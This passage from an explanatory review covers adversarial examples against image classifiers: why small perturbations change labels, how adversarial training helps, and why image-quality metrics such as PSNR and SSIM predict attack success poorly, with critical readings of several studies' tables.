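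The effect on accuracy can be very large. Shi and Ding (2019), in *Understanding and Quantifying Adversarial Examples Existence in Linear Classification*, derived exact error rates for linear classifiers when the images in each of two classes vary around their class average with Gaussian noise. Let μ be the distance from each class average to the boundary, σ the standard deviation of the noise in each pixel value, and ε now the L2 size of the perturbation. The best possible classifier then has an accuracy of Φ(μ/σ) on clean images and Φ((μ − ε)/σ) under attack, where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Reversing the perturbation changes the minus sign to a plus. With 3,072 pixel values, μ = σ and ε = 2σ, the formulas give:

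| Perturbation | L2 size | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 84.1% |
| Random direction | 2σ | 84.1% |
| Towards the wrong class | 2σ | 15.9% |
| The same perturbation, reversed | 2σ | 99.9% |

The three perturbations have the same PSNR, and all are small compared with the natural noise in such an image, which has an L2 size of about 55σ. Computing the last two requires knowing the correct label of each image.

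In practice, clipping can give a perturbation and its negative different PSNRs. A black pixel cannot get darker, so on digits with a black background, clipping removes much of a perturbation that darkens the image and little of one that brightens it. SAM is nearly the same for both signs when the change is small. SSIM can differ more, but that difference depends on how the perturbation relates to the image, while the label depends on how it relates to the classifier's gradient.

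The reversal is exact for a linear classifier and approximate for a neural network. Goodfellow and colleagues tested the approximation on one network and one image of a 4. As they varied ε from negative to positive along the FGSM direction, the network's scores for the ten digits followed long, nearly straight segments. A large enough perturbation of either sign may cause an error.

Perturbations of equal size can also differ in whether they change the content of an image. Shi and Ding made 19 × 19 images whose class depends only on whether the centre square is light or dark, and changed one of them in three ways, each with the same L2 size. Random noise left it looking much the same. One attack changed the centre square, so a person would change the label too. Another attack left the centre square mostly alone and changed the surrounding squares, which are irrelevant to the class, but a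 trained linear classifier still gave the wrong label.

### Random and adversarial noise in deep networks

Deep networks are nonlinear, but many of their parts are nearly linear because that makes the networks easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are therefore linear enough for the same arithmetic to apply, with the gradient in place of the weights.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, put the argument in geometric terms and extended it to curved boundaries. They compared the distance from an image to the nearest point with a different label and the distance to such a point in a random direction. They proved that the second is about √d times the first if the boundary is flat enough. With thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to the shortest path, so only about 1/√d of the distance travelled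 brings the image closer to the boundary. The factor is √d instead of the earlier derivation's √(2d/π) because they limit the L2 size of the perturbation, not the change per pixel value.

They also studied an attacker who can combine only m randomly chosen directions. The smallest successful perturbation is then about √(d/m) times the shortest distance to the decision boundary, which lowers PSNR by 10 · log₁₀(d/m) decibels compared with an unrestricted attack. For a 224 × 224 colour image, the reduction is 52 dB with a single random direction but only 20 dB if the attacker controls 1% of the directions. A small perturbation can therefore change the label even if it is mostly random.

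The proof assumes that the boundary between each pair of nearby classes is smooth and curves very little over the distances involved. The fewer directions the attacker can use, the less curvature the proof allows. It also assumes that these directions are random, but the noise and blur of a real camera may not follow random directions. The result holds only with high probability, and for a single direction it gives a wide range around √d.

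Fawzi and colleagues tested the prediction on four combinations of network and dataset, with 1,000 images each. For attackers who controlled between a quarter and a hundredth of the directions, the average distance was within 10% of the prediction. This is good evidence for the middle of the range, but they tested nothing below one hundredth, which is still about 30 directions on CIFAR-10. The curvature was too hard to measure, but two-dimensional slices through the boundaries looked nearly flat, except where the boundaries of two classes met.

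One demonstration allowed only perturbations built from the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" at various positions and sizes. The perturbed image looked the same as the original photograph, but the network labelled it a pineapple. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) extended the √d result to other kinds of random noise, for linear classifiers with random weights and for classifiers whose decision boundaries are nearly flat near the image.

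### What the linear account leaves out

The linear account explains why direction matters so much, but not why classifiers are fragile in the first place. A classifier is only in danger if s is small compared with ε‖w‖₁. A larger image may increase s as well as the shift, because the differences between real classes can also add up over many pixels. Under Shi and Ding's formula, μ must be about 3σ for an error rate of 0.1% on clean images. To keep that rate under perturbations a tenth as large as the natural noise, μ must be about 8.5σ for d = 3,072 pixel values, and the requirement grows with √d. The linear account does not explain why real classes would fail to meet this requirement.

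Deep networks are also nonlinear over the distances that attacks cover. A linear classifier would have kept losing accuracy as the perturbation budget grew from 2 to 32 intensity steps, but the network that Kurakin and colleagues attacked with FGSM lost little more.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed instead that classifiers learn real patterns that predict the class but that a small change can reverse. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, such as how furry it looks. With two classes labelled y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) is clearly above zero. It is robust if the average stays above zero even when an attacker applies the worst perturbation within the budget to every image. A useful feature that fails this test is "non-robust". Ordinary training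 does not distinguish between the two kinds, because both improve accuracy on clean images.

In their main experiment, they took each CIFAR-10 training image, picked a class at random, perturbed the image slightly so that a standard network assigned it to that class, and relabelled it with that class. To a person, the dataset looks mislabelled, with many dogs labelled as cats or ships. They then trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on ordinary images with correct labels. It got 63.3% right, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing.

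The perturbations might have contained some visible features that helped the new network. So in a second version, all images from the same original class, such as all dogs, received the same wrong label. Anything the network learned from the visible dog would now lower its test accuracy, but it still got 43.7% right. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated both versions in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* and got 62.0% on the first and 33.4% on the second.

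This result is the strongest evidence that the size of a change is a poor guide to its effect on a classifier. The perturbations were the only link between the images and their new labels. They were so small that the images looked almost identical to the originals, yet they contained enough information about the classes for a network to recognise most of the test images.

Ilyas and colleagues also built a training set that kept mainly the features used by a robust network. Ordinary training on it produced a fairly robust classifier. The type of network and the number of pixels were unchanged, so linearity and dimension cannot be the whole explanation. The robustness was limited, however. In the replication by Crawford and colleagues, such a classifier kept 42.2% accuracy at a budget of 3 steps but only 2.0% at 8.

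Several replies have narrowed the claim. Preetum Nakkiran constructed perturbations that fool one network but not others, and found that a new network cannot learn the classes from them. Ilyas and colleagues accept this and claim only that non-robust features are one cause of vulnerability. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, argue that robust and non-robust features are entangled, so a pattern that looks meaningless by itself may be part of a meaningful one. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, question whether non-robust features are useful outside the supervised classification that produced them.

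Crawford and colleagues estimated how often each cause applies. They trained four more copies of a CIFAR-10 network from different random starting points and checked whether perturbations that fooled the original also changed the copies' outputs. If the copies' outputs barely change, the perturbation probably exploits a quirk of one set of weights, which Crawford and colleagues call an "adversarial bug". By their loosest threshold, bugs made up 64% of the successful perturbations at a budget of 1 step, 40% at 3 steps and 0.2% at 8 steps. So most of the successful perturbations with the best quality scores (a PSNR of at least 48 dB) had little effect on the copies.

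Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, write that no explanation of adversarial examples is widely accepted. They suggest one based on superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons. The features then overlap, so activating one slightly activates others. These overlaps do little harm on normal images, but an attacker can activate many features a little so that their side effects add up on one target inside the network, as small effects add up in the linear case.

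In small artificial networks that had to represent 100 features with 20 units, Gorton and Lewis found that more superposition generally meant more vulnerability to attacks, and that training against attacks reduced superposition. In ResNet18, a real network, they could only show that such training reduced an indirect measure of superposition. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) develops the same idea with toy models and public datasets.

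*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) connected this with the features account. In toy networks with 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, adversarial training removed exactly the 70 weak ones. The set-up made this result likely, because the strong features were 30 times as large as the weak ones and the attack's budget was several times the largest value a weak feature could take. The networks also reconstructed their inputs rather than classifying them.

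Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) offer a geometric explanation in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. They sampled images that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence, most of which look like noise to a person. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, these images spread over about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, while real photographs of a class vary along only 10 to 20. If every class fills nearly the whole space, any image is close to all of them. Across 18 networks, the more robust ones had class regions with fewer dimensions, although even the best had about 250. This correlation fits the theory but does not establish which causes which.

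### How adversarial training changes the loss of accuracy

Adversarial training repeatedly attacks the training images and trains the network to label the perturbed versions correctly. In the linear case, an attack with budget ε reduces the score in favour of the correct class by ε‖w‖₁, so training on attacked images favours weights with a smaller L1 norm. The same perturbation budget then shifts the output less.

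Training a network on random noise doesn't protect it against FGSM as well as training it on FGSM perturbations of the same size. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one network on images with every pixel randomly moved up or down by ε, and another partly on FGSM images with the same ε. When tested on FGSM images, the noise-trained network mislabelled 86.2% of them and the FGSM-trained network mislabelled 17.9%. The noisy training images and the FGSM training images had practically the same PSNR.

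The CIFAR-10 results of Crawford and colleagues show the difference under a stronger, iterative attack. Both networks are ResNet50s:

| Budget per pixel value | Lowest possible PSNR | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, adversarial training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | – | 94.1% | 87.8% |
| 3/255 | 38.6 dB | 3.7% | 83.2% |
| 8/255 | 30.1 dB | 0.7% | 61.6% |
| 16/255 | 24.0 dB | 0.7% | 14.2% |

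At a PSNR of 38.6 dB, one network has lost nearly all its accuracy, while the other has lost less than five percentage points. The attack computes separate perturbations for each network, so the images differ, but the PSNR limit is the same. The attack was targeted, and an untargeted one, which accepts any wrong label, would probably have lowered the accuracies further.

Larger networks and more training data have widened the gap. In April 2026, the best entry on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard of RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers, was a network trained with 300 million additional synthetic images. It had 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% accuracy under attack at a budget of 8/255. The standard network in Salvatore and colleagues' comparison had 94.78% clean accuracy and 0% under attack at the same budget. The two classifiers have almost the same clean accuracy, but attacks with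 the same minimum PSNR lower it by about 20 percentage points for the first and 95 for the second.

Typical adversarially trained networks do less well. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compiled results for 186 of them from RobustBench and compared their clean accuracy with that of ordinary networks. The last column below uses only the 90 networks for which Bunzel found a figure for exactly the same architecture:

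| Dataset and budget | Lowest possible PSNR | Mean clean accuracy | Mean accuracy under attack | Clean accuracy lost through adversarial training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 30.1 dB | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 40.9 dB | 91.8% | 76.4% | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 30.1 dB | 66.6% | 32.1% | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 36.1 dB | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points |

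CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images are the same size and have the same L∞ budget. Attacks lower the adversarially trained networks' accuracy by about 34 percentage points on each dataset, but that is 39% of the correct answers on CIFAR-10 and 52% on CIFAR-100. Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on clean images, and the drop under attack doesn't include that loss. For a user who rarely faces attacks, the ordinary network may be more accurate, even though a perturbation with a PSNR of nearly 40 dB can make it wrong almost every time.

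## What did the study that compared all four metrics with accuracy find?

Podder and Ghosh attacked small image classifiers in six ways and reported PSNR, SSIM, ERGAS and SAM alongside accuracy. They concluded that image quality and accuracy under attack are related. Their tables provide little support for this conclusion and contain some numbers that cannot be correct.

### How the experiment worked

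The study used four datasets of small images: MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (photographs in 100 classes) and Fashion-MNIST (grey pictures of ten kinds of clothing). The CIFAR classifiers had three convolutional layers, which scan a picture for local patterns. The MNIST classifier was simpler and had no convolutional layers, despite the paper's title. It passed a list of 784 pixel values through one layer of 128 neurons and then to ten outputs, one per digit. The same layers appear in an introductory tutorial from TensorFlow, the software the study used. Podder and Ghosh trained for five epochs, or passes through the training images, because they expected more to bring only marginal gains.

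The study used six ready-made white-box attacks from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox library: FGSM, BIM, PGD, JSMA, Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool. FGSM had a budget of 0.1. If pixels run from 0 to 1, as they do in the tutorial, this is a tenth of the full range and about three times the common budget of 8/255. The paper gives no budgets for BIM and PGD. It reports accuracy after the attacks but not the networks' clean accuracy, so readers can't tell how far accuracy fell.

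### The six attacks on MNIST

The main comparison covers MNIST only. The paper prints two SSIM values for each attack, and the table here has the first:

| Attack | Accuracy | Loss | PSNR | SSIM | ERGAS | SAM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Carlini-Wagner | 97.7% | 0.074 | 13.4 dB | 0.632 | 78.3 | 0.748 |
| FGSM | 10% | 3.08 | 22.5 dB | 0.89 | 27.1 | 0.28 |
| JSMA | 7.5% | 0.975 | 23.6 dB | 0.93 | 29.7 | 0.236 |
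| BIM | 2% | 16.5 | 22.6 dB | 0.896 | 26.6 | 0.27 |
| PGD | 1.35% | 80.9 | 13.5 dB | 0.62 | 79.7 | 0.749 |
| DeepFool | 0.98% | 2,783 | 2.6 dB | −0.13 | 3,254 | 1.37 |

Podder and Ghosh describe a "discernible relationship" between quality and accuracy. For example, they take FGSM's low ERGAS as a sign of good image quality and infer that better quality goes with less vulnerability. They write that FGSM had the lowest ERGAS of all the attacks, but BIM's is slightly lower, and BIM left the network with a fifth of the accuracy. They also misread PSNR when they say JSMA has the largest error. JSMA has the highest PSNR, which means it has the smallest error.

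The Carlini-Wagner and PGD results are the biggest problem for the conclusion. They differ by 0.1 dB in PSNR, 0.012 in SSIM, less than 2% in ERGAS and 0.001 in SAM, but accuracy is 97.7% under one attack and 1.35% under the other. Someone who saw only the four quality scores would have to predict the same accuracy for both.

The paper reports no correlation coefficients, but anyone can calculate them from the table. These are the Spearman correlations between each metric and accuracy:

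| Metric | Sign expected if quality and accuracy fall together | All six attacks | Without Carlini-Wagner | Without Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PSNR | + | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| SSIM | + | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| ERGAS | − | −0.49 | −0.70 | −0.40 |
| SAM | − | −0.49 | −0.70 | −0.40 |

All four coefficients have the expected sign, but the evidence is weak. In a University of Washington table of critical values, the threshold for six points is 0.886, which unrelated rankings would exceed less than 5% of the time. None of the coefficients comes close. Leaving out Carlini-Wagner raises them to 0.70 in size, but with only five points left, even the 10% level requires 0.90.

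With so few attacks, the coefficients are also sensitive to small differences. PSNR has a lower rank correlation with accuracy than SSIM only because PGD's PSNR is 0.11 dB higher than Carlini-Wagner's. If their order were reversed, the coefficient for PSNR would rise from 0.26 to 0.49. The Pearson correlation between PSNR and accuracy is −0.11, although a positive one would be expected. There may still be a real relation, since six attacks are too few to detect a moderate one reliably.

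### Do the numbers fit together?

The Carlini-Wagner row is suspicious. Its accuracy of 97.7% is about what a network of this kind achieves on unaltered digits, so the attack probably failed. In the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, the L2 version of this attack runs for only ten iterations by default, which may have been too few. But a failed Carlini-Wagner attack would normally leave the image almost unchanged, with a very high PSNR, and the PSNR in the table is 13.4 dB. It is also odd that Carlini-Wagner and PGD match on all four metrics, because the algorithms are so different. The quality scores in this row may come from different images than the accuracy does. If so, the contrast with PGD is an error in the table and is not evidence about the metrics.

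FGSM and BIM are a less striking but more believable example. Their PSNR values are 22.5 and 22.55 dB, and their other three scores are also close, but accuracy is 10% under FGSM and 2% under BIM. One would expect this from a single-step attack and an iterative one with the same budget.

A rough calculation supports the paper's PSNR for FGSM. About four-fifths of the pixels in an MNIST image are black. FGSM would darken roughly half of those, but they can't get any darker, so about 40% of all pixels stay the same and the rest change by 0.1. The mean squared error is then 0.006 and the PSNR is 22.2 dB. The paper gives 22.27 dB in one table and 22.5 dB in another.

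PGD's PSNR of 13.5 dB doesn't fit a budget of 0.1, which cannot produce a PSNR below 20 dB. The library's default budget is 0.3, which allows values down to 10.5 dB. Multiplying all of BIM's changes by three would lower its PSNR from 22.6 to 13.0 dB, close to PGD's. So PGD may have run with the default budget and BIM with a smaller one. By default, the library's PGD also starts from the original image instead of a random point, which makes it essentially BIM. If PGD ran with both defaults, the BIM and PGD rows show essentially the same attack at two budgets. PSNR was 9 dB lower under PGD than under BIM, but accuracy was less than one percentage point lower, because BIM had already reduced it to almost zero.

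DeepFool has the strangest scores. It looks for the smallest change that flips the label, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured the size of those changes on two MNIST networks. Their average L2 size was 20% of the image's own on one network and 11% on the other. FGSM's changes averaged 100% and 39% with the smallest budget that fooled the network on 90% of images. DeepFool's changes were therefore 3.5 to 5 times smaller than FGSM's, but the PSNR values in the six-attack table imply that they were about ten times larger. DeepFool's PSNR of 2.6 dB implies a larger change than erasing the digit and leaving a black square, which would give about 9.5 dB.

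The loss also suggests that something went wrong with DeepFool. For one image, the loss is −ln p, where p is the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. DeepFool stops just past the boundary, where the correct class is almost tied for first place. The average loss should therefore lie between 0.69 (two classes tied, p = 0.5) and 2.3 (all ten tied, p = 0.1), but the paper reports 2,783. JSMA, which also stops once the label changes, has a plausible loss of 0.975. DeepFool may have run with unsuitable settings or produced pixel values far outside the valid range, but the paper doesn't give enough detail to tell.

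The results for FGSM on all four datasets have similar problems. The third column here is the square root of the mean squared error implied by the PSNR, as a share of the full pixel range:

| Dataset | PSNR | Typical pixel change | SSIM | ERGAS | SAM | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 22.27 dB | 8% | 0.882 | 27.1 | 0.28 | 10% |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.60 dB | 12% | 0.71 | 88.3 | 0.25 | 12% |
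| CIFAR-100 | 8.99 dB | 36% | 0.38 | 52.7 | 0.49 | 4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 4.28 dB | 61% | 0.123 | 14.9 | 1.08 | 19% |

With a budget of 0.1, the typical change can't exceed 10%. Only the MNIST value meets this condition.

Fashion-MNIST has the worst PSNR, SSIM and SAM of the four datasets, but also the best ERGAS and the highest accuracy. PSNR and ERGAS should not diverge like this on grey images, where ERGAS is the pixel error divided by the mean brightness. The clothing pictures are about twice as bright as the digits, so the same pixel error should give about half the ERGAS, which matches the reported values of 14.9 for clothing and 27.1 for digits. The ERGAS value is therefore consistent with a perturbation that stayed within the budget, while a PSNR of 4.28 dB would mean the picture was unrecognisable.

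A single mistake in the pixel scale would not by itself explain these errors, because it would shift every PSNR by the same amount, and the values fall short of the 20 dB minimum by 1.4, 11 and 15.7 dB. The library's default perturbation budget of 0.3 would account for the CIFAR-10 value but not the other two. Giving Sewar, the metrics library, arrays in the wrong order could distort SSIM and SAM, but not PSNR, which averages over all pixel values regardless of order. The errors could also come from converting pixels differently for each dataset or comparing mismatched images, but the paper confirms none of these explanations.

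Even if the scores were right, the four datasets would be a poor test. They differed in difficulty, and each had its own network. Random guessing gets 10% right on three of them but only 1% on CIFAR-100, so an accuracy of 10% on MNIST only matches chance, while 4% on CIFAR-100 is above it.

### Comparing networks with different settings

In a second set of experiments, Podder and Ghosh varied one setting of a base network at a time and attacked again with FGSM. The settings were the number of neurons, the dropout rate (the share of neurons switched off at random during training), the number of classes and the optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the weights). They write that improving a network's accuracy under attack also improved scores such as ERGAS and PSNR. For example, going from 128 to 1,000 neurons raised accuracy from 10.5% to 13%.

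This claim is hard to believe because FGSM, at a fixed perturbation budget, moves nearly every pixel by the same amount regardless of the network, so the PSNR on MNIST should stay near 22 dB. The network affects only the direction each pixel moves, and therefore how many changes are clipped at the limits of the pixel range. The paper reports no quality scores for the altered networks, so readers can't check the claim.

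For their final comparison, they combined several changes:

| Dataset | Settings of the improved run | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | Adadelta optimiser, 1,000 neurons, 200 classes | 10% | 37.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adadelta optimiser, budget 0.01, 500 classes | 12% | 18.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | SGD optimiser, budget 0.01, 200 classes | 4% | 21.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Adadelta optimiser, budget 0.01, 500 classes | 19% | 59.7% |

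In three of the four runs, the perturbation budget was ten times smaller than before. This alone raises the PSNR of an FGSM image by 20 dB and weakens the attack, so accuracy should rise too. Quality and accuracy improve together here because of the budget, which the tester sets and doesn't need to measure any image to know. The change of optimiser may also have contributed, but the experiment can't separate the two effects.

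Podder and Ghosh ran only one statistical test, a paired t-test, which is used to judge whether the average difference between each item's measurements before and after the changes is too large to be due to chance. They report significant improvements (p < 0.05) in accuracy, loss, ERGAS, PSNR and SSIM, but not in SAM. They do not state how many pairs they tested.

The t-test can show that accuracy and PSNR each rose on average, but not that the networks with the largest gains in PSNR also had the largest gains in accuracy, so it doesn't test whether PSNR predicts accuracy. If PSNR rose by exactly 20 dB in every run while accuracy rose by 7, 17 and 41 percentage points, both increases could be significant, but no one could tell from PSNR which network gained the most accuracy. Similarly, the non-significant result for SAM concerns only its average change, not whether it predicts accuracy.

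A proper test would keep the classifier and the original images fixed, vary only the perturbation, and check whether the quality scores predict accuracy under attacks that were not used to fit the prediction. The classifier should stay fixed because accuracy depends on it, and full-reference metrics contain no information about it.

The tables for individual settings contain further errors. One accuracy is 1.24, which is impossible for a proportion. The five results for different numbers of neurons are identical to the five for different numbers of classes. In the text, Adam is the optimiser for the original networks, but in the tables the same baseline result is listed under Adadelta, and Adam has a much higher loss (8.6 against 3.08). Without accuracy on unperturbed images, it is also unclear whether the Adadelta network resisted the attack better or had learned less and was less confident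 in its wrong answers.

### What the study supports

The study does support a narrower finding that small networks with no defence lose nearly all their accuracy to several standard white-box attacks. It also supports the claim that iterative attacks can do more harm than FGSM. The best evidence for this is the comparison of FGSM with BIM, because their quality scores are nearly equal. DeepFool's ranking as the most effective attack is less certain because its loss and quality scores are implausible.

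Podder and Ghosh acknowledge that their results may not generalise, though they say the same results hold on the other three datasets. However, the published comparison of six attacks covers only MNIST, and the figures for the other datasets are for FGSM. They also accept that the network's architecture or the dataset might have influenced the outcomes. They question whether accuracy, loss and the four quality metrics capture the effects of an attack at all, and recommend metrics designed for adversarial robustness, comparison with baseline models and standardised tests.

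## Do quality scores predict attack success across many attacks and models?

Quality scores predict attack success poorly across different attacks and classifiers, because some attacks need much larger changes than others and some classifiers resist the same change better. The scores predict success fairly well for one attack on one classifier, where a larger budget worsens the scores and causes more errors. The largest study of the question found correlations close to zero, but its design would probably have hidden even a strong relation.

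### One attack with a growing budget

Petrov and Hospedales (2019), in *Measuring the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, studied how often images that fool one network also fool others. They collected almost 500 photographs that five ImageNet networks all labelled correctly with at least 98% confidence. They ran FGSM, BIM and the Carlini-Wagner attack with settings strong enough to fool the attacked network nearly every time. They then pulled each pixel back to within a fixed distance of its original value, rounded it to a whole number, and tested the result on all the networks. They repeated this for many distances to get a curve for each attack.

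The percentages in the table are average shares of images misclassified, for the version of each attack that carried over best. The PSNR column follows from the largest allowed change:

| Largest change per pixel value | Lowest possible PSNR | FGSM | BIM | Carlini-Wagner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 28.1 dB | 49% | 48% | 48% |
| 20 | 22.1 dB | 63% | 70% | 62% |
| 30 | 18.6 dB | 71% | 81% | 71% |
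| 40 | 16.1 dB | 77% | 86% | 77% |
| 50 | 14.2 dB | 83% | 88% | 81% |
| 60 | 12.6 dB | 87% | 89% | 85% |
| 70 | 11.2 dB | 90% | 89% | 88% |

Within each column, errors almost always increase with distortion. Petrov and Hospedales also plotted accuracy against average SSIM and got curves consistent with the first set, as expected when an attack spreads its changes over the whole image. The columns differ, though. At a limit of 30, BIM caused errors on 81% of images and the other two attacks on 71%.

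*Can Pixels Alone Reveal Image Origin?* (Yao, 2026) reports a smaller and more recent comparison, using classifiers that judge whether a picture is a photograph or the output of a particular image generator. Yao made 64 targeted attacks at a budget of 2/255, repeated them at 8/255, and excluded 14 cases in which the classifier already gave the target label before the attack. Of the other 50 attacks, 45 succeeded at the smaller budget and all 50 at the larger one. Median SSIM fell from about 0.98 to between 0.80 and 0.85, depending on the source and target labels.

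Image quality and classification accuracy again fell together, but a large drop in SSIM yielded only five more successful attacks, because 90% of the attacks had already succeeded.

### Why the relation fades when attacks are pooled

Here is an invented example with two attacks on the same classifier. Attack A is efficient, and attack B needs larger changes to do the same harm:

| Attack (invented data) | PSNR | Success rate |
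| --- | --- | --- |
| A, small budget | 50 dB | 40% |
| A, medium budget | 45 dB | 70% |
| A, large budget | 40 dB | 100% |
| B, small budget | 40 dB | 0% |
| B, medium budget | 35 dB | 30% |
| B, large budget | 30 dB | 60% |

Within each attack, success rises by 30 percentage points for every 5 dB of PSNR lost, and the Pearson correlation between the two is −1. Across all six rows, the correlation is exactly 0. Attack A has higher PSNR and a higher success rate, and this difference between the attacks cancels the trend within them. If the difference were larger, the pooled correlation would be positive, and better image quality would seem to go with more successful attacks.

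Real attacks differ by far more than A and B do. For one sample image, Petrov and Hospedales recorded the mean squared error at which each of five methods first produced a wrong label. Converted to PSNR, their figures are:

| Method | PSNR of the first image with a wrong label |
| --- | --- |
| DeepFool | 51.0 dB |
| Saliency map attack | 32.2 dB |
| Iterative gradient attack | 29.6 dB |
| Blending in random noise | 14.6 dB |
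| Reducing contrast | 10.2 dB |

Every image in this table is a successful attack, yet the PSNR values span 41 dB. From a PSNR of 30 dB alone, a researcher could not tell whether an image was a DeepFool image perturbed well past the point of success or a noisy image far short of it.

Attack success also depends on what the attacker knows about the classifier. Yao attacked a classifier built on CLIP, a widely used image-recognition network, with the same budget of 8/255 each time, and varied only how much information the classifier returned. The attacker used this output to build a substitute classifier and attacked the substitute. All the attacks succeeded when the classifier returned a score for every class, and 75% succeeded when it returned only the winning label. None succeeded when it returned a yes or no and could withhold a result in borderline cases. The minimum PSNR was 30.1 dB in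 each case.

Yao also tried the method with the same budget on a ResNet-18, a network unrelated to CLIP. It made the network accept 45 of 117 generated images as real (38%), but it failed in all 122 attempts to make a real photograph pass as generated. Success therefore depended on the direction of the deception, even with the network, attack method and budget fixed.

### The study with 3,500 configurations

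*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Curl, Ampomah and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of how attack success relates to PSNR and SSIM. It used four sets of medical images: tissue samples, skin lesions, retinas and chest X-rays. The models were four convolutional networks and three vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and compare them all with one another. Each model was tested against seven attacks, including FGSM and PGD, at five perturbation budgets from 2/255 to 32/255.

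They computed each set of perturbed images on one network and tested it on every network of the same kind. A configuration is one combination of dataset, budget, attack, network used to compute the perturbation and network tested. The convolutional networks contributed 2,240 configurations and the transformers 1,260. These are the Pearson correlations:

| Pair | Sign expected if worse quality means more success | Transformers | Convolutional networks | All 3,500 |
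| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Success rate and SSIM | − | 0.05 | −0.17 | −0.11 |
| Success rate and PSNR | − | −0.03 | −0.05 | −0.04 |
| Success rate and L2 | + | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| SSIM and PSNR | + | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| SSIM and L2 | − | −0.96 | −0.96 | −0.96 |

SSIM, PSNR and L2 are strongly correlated. The Spearman correlation between PSNR and L2 is −1, as it must be for images of the same size. The correlation between SSIM and PSNR is more informative, but it may depend on the choice of attacks. All seven attacks limit the largest change per pixel and tend to spread their changes over the whole image. SSIM and PSNR might agree less under an attack that changed a few pixels strongly.

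Image-quality scores correlate very weakly with attack success. The largest pooled correlation, −0.11 for SSIM, corresponds to about 1% of the variation in success rates. Curl and colleagues conclude that success is "decoupled" from image quality and that papers should report both. Reporting both is sensible whatever the correlations are, since a success rate doesn't measure how visible an attack was. But the correlations may not be enough to show that quality can't predict success.

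#### Success hardly varied with the budget

Curl and colleagues note that success rates barely changed as the perturbation budget grew. The budget increased sixteenfold across the five values tested, which lowers PSNR by roughly 24 dB. Average white-box success stayed between 93.1% and 94.1% for the convolutional networks and between 99.5% and 100% for the transformers. Black-box success, meaning success on networks other than the one attacked, stayed between 75.5% and 79.0% for the convolutional networks and between 91.4% and 92.8% for the transformers.

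This flatness is better seen as the cause of the low correlations than as further evidence of decoupling, which is how they treat it. The Pearson coefficient divides by the standard deviation of each quantity, so it is undefined when either quantity is constant. On the chest X-rays, the transformers' average success rate was 100% in both the white-box and the black-box tests, so no score could correlate with it.

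Attack success varied mostly for reasons unrelated to the perturbation budget. For example, black-box success against convolutional networks averaged 52.8% on chest X-rays and 95.4% on skin lesions. Suppose increasing the budget raises success in even steps from 75.5% to 79.0%, which contributes a standard deviation of about 1.2 percentage points. If differences between datasets, networks and attacks add a standard deviation of 12 points, the correlation between PSNR and success would be about −0.1, even though the budget has the same effect in every configuration.

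Differences between the tested networks add variation that no full-reference metric could explain. Curl and colleagues computed the quality scores once for each set of perturbed images and reused them for every network tested, so the 3,500 configurations contain only 980 separate sets of scores. Inception-v3 misclassified 81% to 82% of the perturbed images computed on other networks, while ResNet50 misclassified only 72% to 74%, even though many of the images were the same for both.

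However, pooling different datasets doesn't fully explain the weak correlation between attack success and SSIM. Within single datasets, the correlation was still only −0.125 for retinas and between −0.001 and 0.038 for the other three. Success rates that varied little would produce this result.

#### Why success may have been high before the attack

Success rates of 75% or more at a budget of 2/255 are surprisingly high for black-box attacks. In Petrov and Hospedales's experiment, a limit five times as large produced errors on about half the images, even though their average included the attacked network itself. They chose images that the networks classified with high confidence, which makes attacks harder. The two studies also differ in how well the classifiers had learned their task.

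Curl and colleagues used networks trained on ImageNet, without further training on the medical images. ImageNet's classes are everyday things such as dogs and washing machines, not retinal diseases. The paper doesn't explain how the networks' outputs were matched with the medical labels, and it gives no accuracy on unperturbed images. It defines success rate as the share of inputs that a network misclassifies after the perturbation, including those it misclassified before.

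If the networks were guessing, the attacks did not cause most of the reported success. A random guess among nine equally common tissue types is wrong 89% of the time, and a guess among five retinal grades is wrong 80% of the time. A network that had to choose among ImageNet's 1,000 classes would almost always be wrong. Without results at a budget of zero, nobody can tell how many errors the attacks caused.

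The black-box results for the individual attacks fit this explanation. Their averages all lie between 80.5% and 81.4%, although the attacks range from a single FGSM step to elaborate iterative methods designed to carry over to other networks. The averages would probably differ more if most of the errors came from the perturbations rather than from networks that failed on most images anyway.

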